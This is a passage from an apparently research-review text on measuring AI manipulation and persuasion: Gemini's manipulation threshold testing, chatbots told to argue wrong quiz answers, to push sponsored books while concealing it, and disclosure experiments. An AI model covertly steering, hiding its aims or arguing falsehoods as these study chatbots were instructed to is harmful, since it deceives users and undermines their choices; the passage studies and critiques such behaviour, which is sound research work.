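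A group that answered twice without cards or a chatbot would show how easily people's preferences change in each subject. Using the same kind of card in every subject would help too.

### Use in Gemini's safety testing

Google uses this method to decide whether its models are safe to release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. A model reaches the new threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it would reasonably lead to harm on a severe scale.

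Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 saw cards. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company found no significant difference in their effects on people. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented the nine larger studies as the basis for this kind of testing.

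The lack of a significant difference between the two models is weak evidence that they are equally influential. Even with 421 people per model, the true difference would have to be about 10 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the 421 people were split between the two models, the difference would have to be about 14 points. It would have to be larger still for flipped beliefs, because only people who start on the opposing side can flip.

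The threshold concerns severe harm, while the study measured opinions, petitions and small donations. To infer the risk of severe harm from those results, the company has to judge how many people would talk to such a model, who would control it and what it would talk them into. An experiment with cards can inform that judgement, but a model could easily pass the test and still do damage if someone used it on millions of people.

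### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Harm is easier to measure when the advisor argues about a question with a known answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, or with another participant who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They warned quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

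A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, another older model, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Persuader | No persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

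When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share of wrong answers rose from 29.8% to 44.9%. Each wrong answer cost the quiz taker money, so no proxy is needed. The same calculation as in the fund study gives a break-even point for Claude of 15.1 / 27.3, or about 55%, nearly the same as the fund chatbot's. DeepSeek's is about 68%, because people in that experiment already knew more of the answers and had less to gain from help.

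People also followed Claude's wrong arguments less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points with each new question. The effect of its arguments for right answers did not clearly decline, which suggests that people learned to distrust some of its claims.

This experiment measures harm well, but it doesn't isolate lying. When the assigned answer changes from right to wrong, the persuader loses the best evidence and has to argue against things the quiz taker may know. Claude could mislead someone with a false statement, a true but irrelevant one or a confident tone. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did, and that this statistically accounted for a small part of its advantage. The researchers didn't assign this wording, so the finding has the same weakness as the correlations with fear and guilt.

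Later evidence points to a different explanation, the speed and volume of the models' writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters, on British policy questions. The models used such extreme words less than people did but were more persuasive. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

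To test this, the researchers randomly assigned some people to an AI that roughly matched the debaters' message length and pace. Its influence on people's attitudes fell by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, which put it level with debaters who had practised against the AI. Because the assignment was random, this drop is evidence that length and speed together caused part of the AI's advantage. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the researchers think making fewer claims is what reduced its influence. That is plausible, but shorter, slower messages differ in other ways, such as giving people more time to think of objections.

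### A donation is not automatically a harm

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what people did with real money. In their last experiment, 2,888 people had an online conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve. Others talked to professional fundraisers, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

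Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). The AI's effect on behaviour was large, and the comparison with the control group rules out the explanation that simply chatting with an AI makes people generous. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, a chatbot with no amount to promote had no detectable effect on donations.

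A donor ends up with less money but may be glad to have helped, so the loss alone doesn't show that the AI made her decision worse. If researchers counted every donation as harmful because it costs the giver money, a fundraiser for an excellent charity would do more harm the more she raised. If they counted the benefit to children, the result would depend on what the charity did with the money. Researchers could instead tell donors about the chatbot's instructions, let them check its claims, and then ask what they would give.

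Hackenburg and colleagues invited the same people back about four and a half months later and gave them another £1. The effects of both the AI and the fundraisers on donations were no longer detectable. People had apparently not become lasting supporters, but this doesn't mean they regretted the first gift.

The attitude experiments also suggest that false claims may not be a reliable sign of a manipulative advisor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. These are again correlations, since nobody randomly assigned true and false claims. A cleaner test would give two groups the same number of claims, at the same length and in the same style, but include some false claims in only one group.

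### True but selective advice

None of these experiments settles the case of an advisor that has a hidden goal and makes only true statements. For example, the investor with 45 units might be unable to see the fees and have to ask the chatbot. The chatbot could correctly answer that B's management fee is 3% and A's is 9%, without mentioning that B takes an order fee of 6 units and A only 2, which makes A the better choice for her.

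A fact-checker would pass this answer, and a judge would find no appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. We can still show that the advice hurt her, because B is a dominated option. Whether it was manipulation depends on the definition. Sabour and colleagues would call it manipulation because the goal was hidden. Akbulut and colleagues would not call it rational persuasion, which they say requires transparent goals, but it contains none of the eight cues they count. It would count toward their measure of efficacy but score zero on their measure of propensity.

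The study's control group read information cards without knowing that the researchers had picked them to favour one side, so the cards were selective advice with an undisclosed direction. Between 31% and 46% of the people who started on the other side changed their minds after reading the cards, although some might have done so anyway. Because the study compares the chatbots with these cards, it subtracts the effect of selective information instead of measuring it.

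Researchers could measure the effect of selective advice with two chatbots that recommend the same option and give the same number of true facts. One would give only facts that favour the option, while the other would include the most important facts against it. If 70% of people took the option after the selective advice and 45% after the fuller advice, the selection would account for 25 percentage points. Researchers could then show everyone the missing facts and let them choose again.

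*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses part of this approach. Participants talk to an AI agent with a hidden incentive, say what they think it was trying to achieve, and judge its advice again after learning the incentive. Their second judgement shows how they feel about the incentive, which may not match the quality of the advice. A person may reject good advice because she dislikes the incentive, or keep following bad advice because nobody has told her about the order fee.

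Even the two-chatbot experiment needs a list of the facts that a fair advisor would mention. For the index funds, the list is just two fees for each provider. For the sleep supplements, it might include the morning grogginess, the price, the quality of the evidence and the option of taking nothing, and reasonable people would disagree about what could be left out. Any short answer leaves something out, even a neutral advisor's. Researchers can measure how much an omission changes people's choices, but they have to decide what those people were entitled to know before they can say that it misled them.

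## Whether people notice steering, and what disclosure changes

An advisor with a hidden goal may influence people partly because they don't know about the goal. If so, telling them before they choose should weaken the influence, and telling them afterwards should lead some of them to change their minds. Researchers can test both predictions. They can also ask people whether they noticed any steering, but the answers are harder to interpret, because a person can notice that a chatbot favours something and be happy to go along with it.

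Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024) reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that a chatbot could shift consumers' preferences without their noticing. Their report came before Sabour and colleagues published their trial of covert influence. A larger experiment from 2026 added a realistic shop and let people reconsider once they knew what had happened.

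### A shop with randomly sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books they saw.

One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without a label. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, which found five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the chat placement group, the sponsored book came first, but every book had its original catalogue description. In the persuasion group, the chatbot wrote the descriptions and had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book. A fourth group got the same kind of persuasion, with a warning that the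 chatbot would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label next to each promoted book. In the concealed persuasion group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without making them suspicious.

The table gives the main results, as percentages of each group of 400 to 404 people.

| | Search placement | Chat placement | Persuasion | Persuasion with labels | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
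| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4 | 26.8 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 40.7 |
| Said they noticed bias | 11.7 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 39.9 | 14.6 |
| Detection accuracy | 2.9 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 35.1 | 9.5 |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1 | 30.3 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| Kept it after the debriefing | 31.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 33.8 | 33.0 |

People picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search group chose one barely more often, and replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over chat placement, which used the same interface.

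Each chatbot user talked to one of five models, assigned at random. In the persuasion group, the share of choices that were sponsored ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

The chatbots in both the persuasion and concealed persuasion groups had instructions never to reveal that a book was sponsored or that they were trying to persuade anyone, so comparing the two groups doesn't test open against hidden influence. The difference was that the concealed version made a subtler sales pitch. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 29 words longer than its descriptions of other books, compared with 67 words longer in the persuasion group. The subtler pitch persuaded fewer people, and fewer people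 noticed it.

The chatbots could usually steer people without lying. In the persuasion group, provably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of unsponsored ones. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unsponsored books, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. These last two patterns were also the strongest predictors of whether people chose a sponsored book. This is some evidence that selective advice works, but it is only a correlation.

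The labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.6 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Salvi and colleagues are right that this isn't a significant reduction, but it isn't evidence that labels do nothing, since a reduction of 12 points would also fit the data. The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because the researchers ran the persuasion group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February. More than half of the people who had a warning and labels in front of them still took a sponsored book.

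### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Everyone who said no scored zero.

A group's average therefore combines two things:

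detection accuracy = share who reported bias × average accuracy of those who did

For the persuasion group, the score is 22.3% × 80.1% = 17.9%. It is low because most people reported no bias. Those who did report bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

Even 22.3% may overstate how many people noticed the persuasion. About 11% of people in the two placement groups also reported bias, and in the search group their guesses about which books were sponsored were hardly better than chance. Some people apparently report bias whatever they have seen. The share who reported bias in the concealed persuasion group did not differ significantly from the share in the search group, although nearly twice as many people in the concealed persuasion group chose sponsored books.

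The zeros are harder to interpret in the labelled group. Salvi and colleagues take its score of 35.1% to mean that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books, despite the labels. But the survey question was about bias, not labels. A participant could have seen every "Sponsored" label and decided that openly advertising a book isn't bias. To find out how many people overlooked the labels, researchers would have to ask participants which books had one.

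Detection accuracy also doesn't show whether people were manipulated. The search group had the lowest accuracy, but its choices were close to what chance would produce, so there was little influence to detect. The labelled group had the highest accuracy, yet it also had the second-highest rate of sponsored choices. Some of its members may have liked the sound of a sponsored book.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

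Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. The researchers picked that amount because almost everyone in a pilot had preferred $2 to the book, while about 35% had turned down $1. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and asked participants to make the same choice again. The second choice determined what participants received. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid out the price of the book instead of sending it, but nobody knew during the experiment that this would happen.

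Before the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups kept their books slightly more often than people in the placement groups, though none of the differences was significant after correction. After the debriefing, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 3.2 points in the chat placement group and 1.2 points in the search group.

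The 5-point fall looks small partly because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book left to give up. Of the roughly 461 people in the three persuasion groups who first kept their book, 73 switched to the cash, or about 16%. In the search group, 10 of 133 did, or about 8%.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people exposed to persuasion stood by their choices as often as people who weren't. The best support comes from the second round, when everyone knew about the sponsorship. People in the persuasion groups still kept their books about as often as people in the search group (32% to 34%, compared with 32%). If the chatbots had talked people into books they had no use for, the persuasion groups should have kept theirs less often.

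But the test can miss a large loss, because it detects one only when the book's value to its owner falls from above a dollar to below it. Suppose the chatbot's praise makes a book seem worth $6 to a reader, and after the debriefing she thinks it is worth $2. She keeps the book both times, so her loss doesn't appear in the results. The researchers also didn't offer a different book, so a reader who now wished she had picked another title would still keep hers if she valued it at more than a dollar.

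More than 60% of people preferred a dollar, so it is also hard to describe them as content with their choices. The results make it unlikely that persuasion left people with much less valuable books on average, at least near the $1 mark, but they don't show that people got the book they would have liked best. To test that, researchers could let participants choose again from the same five books, this time with the catalogue descriptions, and have a second group choose again without a debriefing.

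The debriefing may have put people off books that suited them. In the chat placement group, the chatbot hadn't praised any book over another, and sponsored choices were less than 7 points above chance. Yet 14 of the 122 people who had kept their book before the debriefing gave it up after it. The labelled group already knew about the promotion and still reacted to the debriefing as strongly as the other two persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, told people more than the labels had. It could also have made them resent a book they would have enjoyed. The group totals include people who had picked unsponsored books against the chatbot's advice. If they gave up their books as often as everyone else, the debriefing was putting people off their books rather than correcting mistakes.

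### Steering towards a random book

The experiment is very good at detecting steering because it assigned sponsorship at random. A sponsored book is on average as good for the reader as the other four, so only its position and the chatbot's pitch can explain why people chose it more than a fifth of the time.

For the same reason, choosing a sponsored book isn't necessarily harmful, so the 61.2% figure is a rate of influence rather than a rate of harmful decisions. If a reader would enjoy all five books equally, steering doesn't leave her worse off. If she would clearly prefer one, there is a one-in-five chance that it is the sponsored book. Otherwise the chatbot argues against her favourite, and she may end up with a book she likes less, but the experiment doesn't measure how much less.

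Real sponsorship isn't random. A publisher might pay to promote a book that nobody would otherwise buy, which would make steering more harmful to readers. A shop might instead match sponsored books to readers' tastes. Salvi and colleagues expect this to persuade even more people, but it could also do them less harm.

### Saying what the chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested whether such a disclosure makes a persuasive chatbot less persuasive, and whether also disclosing its purpose helps.

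The study recruited 1,500 adults in the UK. Each rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was told to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

The researchers randomly varied what people saw before and during the chat:

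- The control group (509 people) saw no disclosure.
- The label group (494) saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation.
- The intent group (497) saw the same card with more information. It warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to keep quiet about it, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions themselves. The banner also mentioned the chatbot's purpose.

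The server that ran the chatbot had no information about who was in which group, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to the disclosure.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the intent group. After adjustment for people's first answers, the intent disclosure reduced the rise by 6.8 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

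The researchers tested the label's effect with an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is small rather than just undetected. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The whole interval lies within those limits, so they could conclude that the label made practically no difference. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment would pass such a test only if the limits were very wide.

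The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In the control group, 98% already knew that they had talked to a chatbot.

The shifts also include any effect of answering twice. If that effect were 2 points, the chatbot's influence would have fallen from 10.6 points to 4.3, a cut of about 60% instead of half. People who know that a chatbot wants to change their mind may also be reluctant to admit that it did, which would make the disclosure look more effective than it was. But people in the intent group did argue back more, with 15.5% writing an explicit objection such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in the other two groups.

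People in the intent group also rated the chatbot 0.6 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale, although it had the same instructions in every group. Such ratings evidently depend on what people know about an advisor as well as what it does, so researchers can't use them alone to decide whether its messages were manipulative.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 policies on which an earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion, so the shifts would probably be smaller on other topics. Their intent disclosure also told people both the chatbot's purpose and that the chatbot was hiding it. The hiding may have alarmed people more than the purpose itself, and a campaign that never told its chatbot to hide anything would have no concealment to disclose. The effect might also fade as people get used to these warnings.

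### Why the two experiments differ

These results seem to conflict. Readers who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels still followed the chatbot, while people who knew a chatbot was trying to change their political views resisted it.

Chance alone probably can't explain the gap between the effects of the labels and the intent disclosure. In the book experiment, labels cut the chatbot's influence, measured as the increase in sponsored choices over chat placement, by 17%, with a confidence interval extending up to about 37%. In the UK, the intent disclosure cut the shift in attitudes by 54%, with an interval from roughly 35% to 73%. The intervals barely overlap, but they ignore some of the uncertainty, and the first result concerns choices while the second concerns attitudes.

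The disclosures differed in content. The "Sponsored" label marked a product, and the warning said only that the chatbot would promote some products. The UK card quoted the chatbot's instructions. A reader could see sponsorship as routine advertising, but she would find it hard to see an instruction to secretly change her opinion that way. In the fund study, presenting the chatbot as the service of a bank with a stake in the sale also made no detectable difference.

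Timing explains the debriefing's small effect better than it explains the difference between the labels and the card, both of which people saw before and during the conversation. The debriefing came after people had chosen a book and decided whether to keep it, so acting on it meant reversing a decision, and the only alternative to the book was a dollar.

The kind of choice probably matters most. Someone who distrusts a political argument can return to the opinion she held a few minutes earlier. A reader who distrusts the praise for a sponsored book still has to pick something, and the label doesn't help her choose among the other four books. If the chatbot described those four in a few dull words, the sponsored book may still seem the most attractive. She also risks little by following a sponsored recommendation for a free novel.

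Researchers could test this explanation by adding two more groups to the book experiment. One would see the chatbot's full instructions, and the other would see the "Sponsored" labels along with the original catalogue descriptions. If the descriptions reduced sponsored choices and the instructions didn't, readers mainly lacked information about the alternatives.

### When resistance is a mistake

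Making an advisor less persuasive doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's automated fact-check classed 95.7% of their chatbot's claims as accurate. The people who resisted it may have been protecting themselves from one-sided advocacy or ignoring good evidence. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the policies had no right answer.

In the fund study, the rate of bad choices was 36.3% without advice, 65.6% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and 12.8% when it promoted the better one. If a disclosure halved the chatbot's influence in both cases, the rate would fall to about 51% when it promoted the worse fund and rise to about 25% when it promoted the better one.

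| How often the chatbot promotes the better fund | Bad choices without disclosure | Bad choices with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 55% | 46% |
| 50% of the time | 39% | 38% |
| 80% of the time | 23% | 30% |

A disclosure like this moves the harmful-decision rate halfway back to what it would be without advice, which helps if the advisor is usually wrong but hurts if it is usually right.

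A more useful disclosure would make people reject bad advice but not good advice. For instance, investors who learned that the chatbot was instructed to promote one fund might work out the fees themselves. Researchers could test this by showing the chatbot's instructions to a random half of investors and counting bad choices separately for each promoted fund.

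## Real stakes, later decisions and everyday use

Participants in the fund study could lose at most about 13p by picking the wrong fund. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension or an illness can lose far more, but it would be unethical for researchers to recreate such losses. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Pro on more than 10,000 people, accept that an online study is "necessarily removed from real-world settings". They left the personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research, along with conversations about mental health, companionship and romance.

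Ethical precautions can also make the advisor in a study safer than it would otherwise be. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) first tried their relationship-advice chatbots on 119 people. The model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. That was the right thing to do, but it meant their main study tested a gentler advisor than the one they started with.

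The participants in the main study may not be typical either. Their median age was 32, and about 65% had a university degree. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how AI agents respond to manipulative web design, cites earlier research in which older and less educated consumers were more susceptible to such designs. If the same is true of chatbots, studies of young graduates will underestimate how easily chatbots steer the public.

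Other features of an experiment could make the estimate too high. Participants usually discuss an invented problem, and they have to exchange a set number of messages and then choose at once. At home, a person can close the chat, ask her sister or wait a week. But she may also use the same chatbot for months and come to trust it more than a participant would after ten minutes, which could make the estimate too low.

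Even if the fund study's effects were the same outside the laboratory, the rate of harm there would also depend on how many people ask a chatbot and how often its advice is bad. Suppose 200 of 1,000 investors ask a chatbot, and it recommends the worse fund to 150 of them and the better fund to the other 50. At the study's rates, its advice would add about 44 bad choices and prevent about 12, so the harmful-decision rate among all 1,000 investors would rise by only about 3 percentage points.

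### Acting on personal advice

Researchers can get closer to real life by letting people discuss their own problems and later asking what they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, run at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to *Stop asking AI for life advice* in Popular Science, the follow-up was two weeks later, and the figure was 60% for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations.

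Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term difference in well-being between people who received advice and a control group that had casual conversations.

The 75% figure includes people who would have done the same thing without the advice, so it doesn't measure the advice's effect. For example, a chatbot might tell someone to talk to her manager when she already planned to. To measure the effect, researchers could ask everyone which steps they were considering, give advice to one group but not to a control group, and then ask both groups which steps they took. If 75% of the advice group and 55% of the control group talked to their managers, the advice would account for the difference of 20 percentage points.

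People may also exaggerate how closely they followed the advice. Someone who said she would get more sleep may not want to admit that she didn't, and she can easily claim that she did. If participants agreed, researchers could check some actions, such as booking a doctor's appointment, against records.

Well-being is a useful outcome because researchers can measure it without deciding which career or relationship is right for someone. But it is a crude measure of advice. A person who leaves a bad relationship may feel worse two weeks later and much better after a year. The average effect can also be near zero if the advice helped some people and harmed others. And because the control group had conversations too, the comparison doesn't capture any benefit of simply having one.

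The trial is therefore good evidence that people say they act on a chatbot's advice about serious matters, and it found no evidence of a lasting average benefit. It doesn't show that the advice was harmless. To show that, researchers would need a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a meaningful fall in well-being, and they would need to analyze separately the people who received the worst advice.

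### Five days with the same chatbot

In their main study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes each day, five days in a row. Each day had an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that kept no information between conversations, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a questionnaire.

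Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more useful and competent, and became more willing to follow its advice. The researchers attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure rather than personalisation. That is plausible, but people also discussed a new topic each day and got used to the questions. The study had no group that discussed relationships for five days without AI, so we can't separate these explanations.

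After five days, people whose chatbot kept no information and people whose chatbot remembered conversations had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This is the study's most worrying result, because if chatbots put people off better advisors, the harm could be large and would never appear in a count of bad choices made during the conversations. But here too, the study can't show whether the chatbots caused the decline, because it had no group without a chatbot. People whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The groups were randomly assigned, so the type of personalisation may make some difference.

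After the first conversation, people were less willing to follow advice from either personalised chatbot than from the unpersonalised one, which kept no information, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them already. This can't explain the result for the chatbot with a memory, because it had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day. The researchers note that its instructions also differed from those of the unpersonalised chatbot. That difference better explains the result for this group.

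At the end of the study, participants did a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household item. Some of the uses were impossible. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted. People whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted more of the plausible ones, but that wouldn't be over-reliance, because those suggestions were sound.

People in the three groups gave similar ratings of how deep and intimate their conversations were. But the conversation logs show that the number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.25 per day with the chatbot that remembered conversations, compared with 0.16 with the unpersonalised one. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. If the difference is real, people were sharing more without noticing, and a study that relied on self-reports would have missed it.

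Longer studies also lose participants. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first day, 999 completed all five days, a dropout rate of just under 10%. The published counts imply that another 40 people started the first session but didn't finish it. Including them would raise dropout to about 13%. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

Equal dropout rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Suppose 100 people start with an advisor and 100 without one, and 10 leave each group. Of the 90 left in each group, 27 choose badly with the advisor and 18 without it, so the difference appears to be 10 percentage points. If everyone who left the advisor group chose badly and everyone who left the other group chose well, the true difference would be 19 points. If the reverse were true, it would be −1 point. Researchers can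 narrow this range by following up with those who leave and by comparing their first-day answers with everyone else's.

### Later decisions without the advisor

Most experiments measure only the decision that the advisor helped with. But good advice can improve that decision and leave a person worse at making the next one, if she has stopped practising or lost track of the problem.

In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were fake, according to MIT News. Participants were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined.

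We can't subtract one of these figures from the other. If the 21% is a relative gain, someone who was right 60% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with help, a gain of about 13 percentage points.

A more serious problem is the comparison behind the 15-point fall. MIT News describes a change from participants' own earlier performance and doesn't mention a group that never used AI. People may have grown bored over the four weeks, or the later news items may have been harder. With such a group, researchers could calculate

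effect of AI use on unassisted skill = change among AI users − change among people who never used AI

AI use would account for 10 of the 15 points if the second group's accuracy had fallen by 5 points, and for none of them if it had fallen by 15.

The MIT researchers also linked some styles of conversation, such as asking guiding questions instead of giving the answer, with better performance later. Plausibly, this is because answering questions gives people practice. But the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already willing to think the problem through. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers would test the practice explanation directly.

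Poulidis, Ge and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in chess. They recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told them that they had reached such a moment, and in the rest they had no AI help.

Players who saw the best move did better at that moment than players who got only a warning, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Warnings still improved the immediate decision, and they also led to stronger play afterwards. For expert players, warnings gave more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move.

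The advice in this experiment was highly accurate, so bad recommendations can't explain the later mistakes. The researchers think that being told what to do interrupted players' own thinking and reduced their effort. But the recommended move may have led to a position that the player didn't understand and would never have reached alone. Researchers could separate these explanations by having some players start from that position with no prior advice. If these players made as many mistakes as the advised players, the unfamiliar position would be the main problem.

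Poulidis and colleagues included games without AI, which gave them a better comparison than the one reported for the news study. But they don't describe a separate group of players who never had AI. If players got used to the help and then played worse without it, their performance in the games without AI would be too low a baseline, and the tool would look more useful than it was.

Both kinds of help still led to better play than no help, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit. Whether they would in everyday life depends on how often the advisor is available. Suppose a person who never uses a chatbot is right 70% of the time. After a month of use, she is right 82% of the time with it and 60% without it. If s is the share of decisions she makes with the chatbot, her overall accuracy is

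82s + 60(1 − s)

This is higher than 70% only if s is more than about 0.45. She gains if the chatbot helps with at least half of her decisions but loses if it helps with a quarter of them.

### When nobody learns what would have happened

In a real institution, a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released, and if a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

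In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure whether AI recommendations reduce a judge's mistakes without knowing how many mistakes the judge makes. They used a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person gets a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or has to pay cash bail.

The Public Safety Assessment, a computer formula, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

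The judge can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demanding cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime with a signature bond. The court can observe the first mistake, but nobody can observe the second. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
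| Signature bond, new crime (mistake) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 600 | 610 | +10 |
| Cash bail (might be a mistake) | 250 | 260 | +10 |

Because chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime with a signature bond. Suppose it is 700. Without recommendations, 600 of them got a signature bond, so the judge needlessly demanded cash bail from the other 100. With recommendations, 610 got a signature bond, so the judge needlessly demanded cash bail from 90. In total, the judge makes 150 + 100 = 250 mistakes without recommendations and 130 + 90 = 220 with them.

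If the true number is 800 instead, the judge needlessly demanded cash bail from 200 people without recommendations and 190 with them. The totals are then 350 and 320. We don't know which totals are right, but in both cases the recommendations prevent 30 mistakes per 1,000. In general,

change in mistakes = change in signature bonds followed by a crime − change in signature bonds followed by no crime

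In the example, this is −20 − 10 = −30. The unknown number of people who would commit no crime cancels out because it is the same in both groups. Researchers can also give the two kinds of mistake different weights, for example if they consider needless cash bail half as bad as a new crime.

The real data covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the recommendations did influence the judge. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The share of people who had to pay cash bail also barely changed (25.2% without recommendations and 25.6% with them), so the formula mostly affected who had to pay it.

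These data were interim, and the researchers used them to demonstrate the method, not to reach a final conclusion about the formula. They also estimated what would happen if the formula replaced the judge. The formula never made the decision in the trial, so they could only calculate a range of possible error rates. Even so, it would clearly have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did. It recommended cash bail for many people who got signature bonds and caused no trouble.

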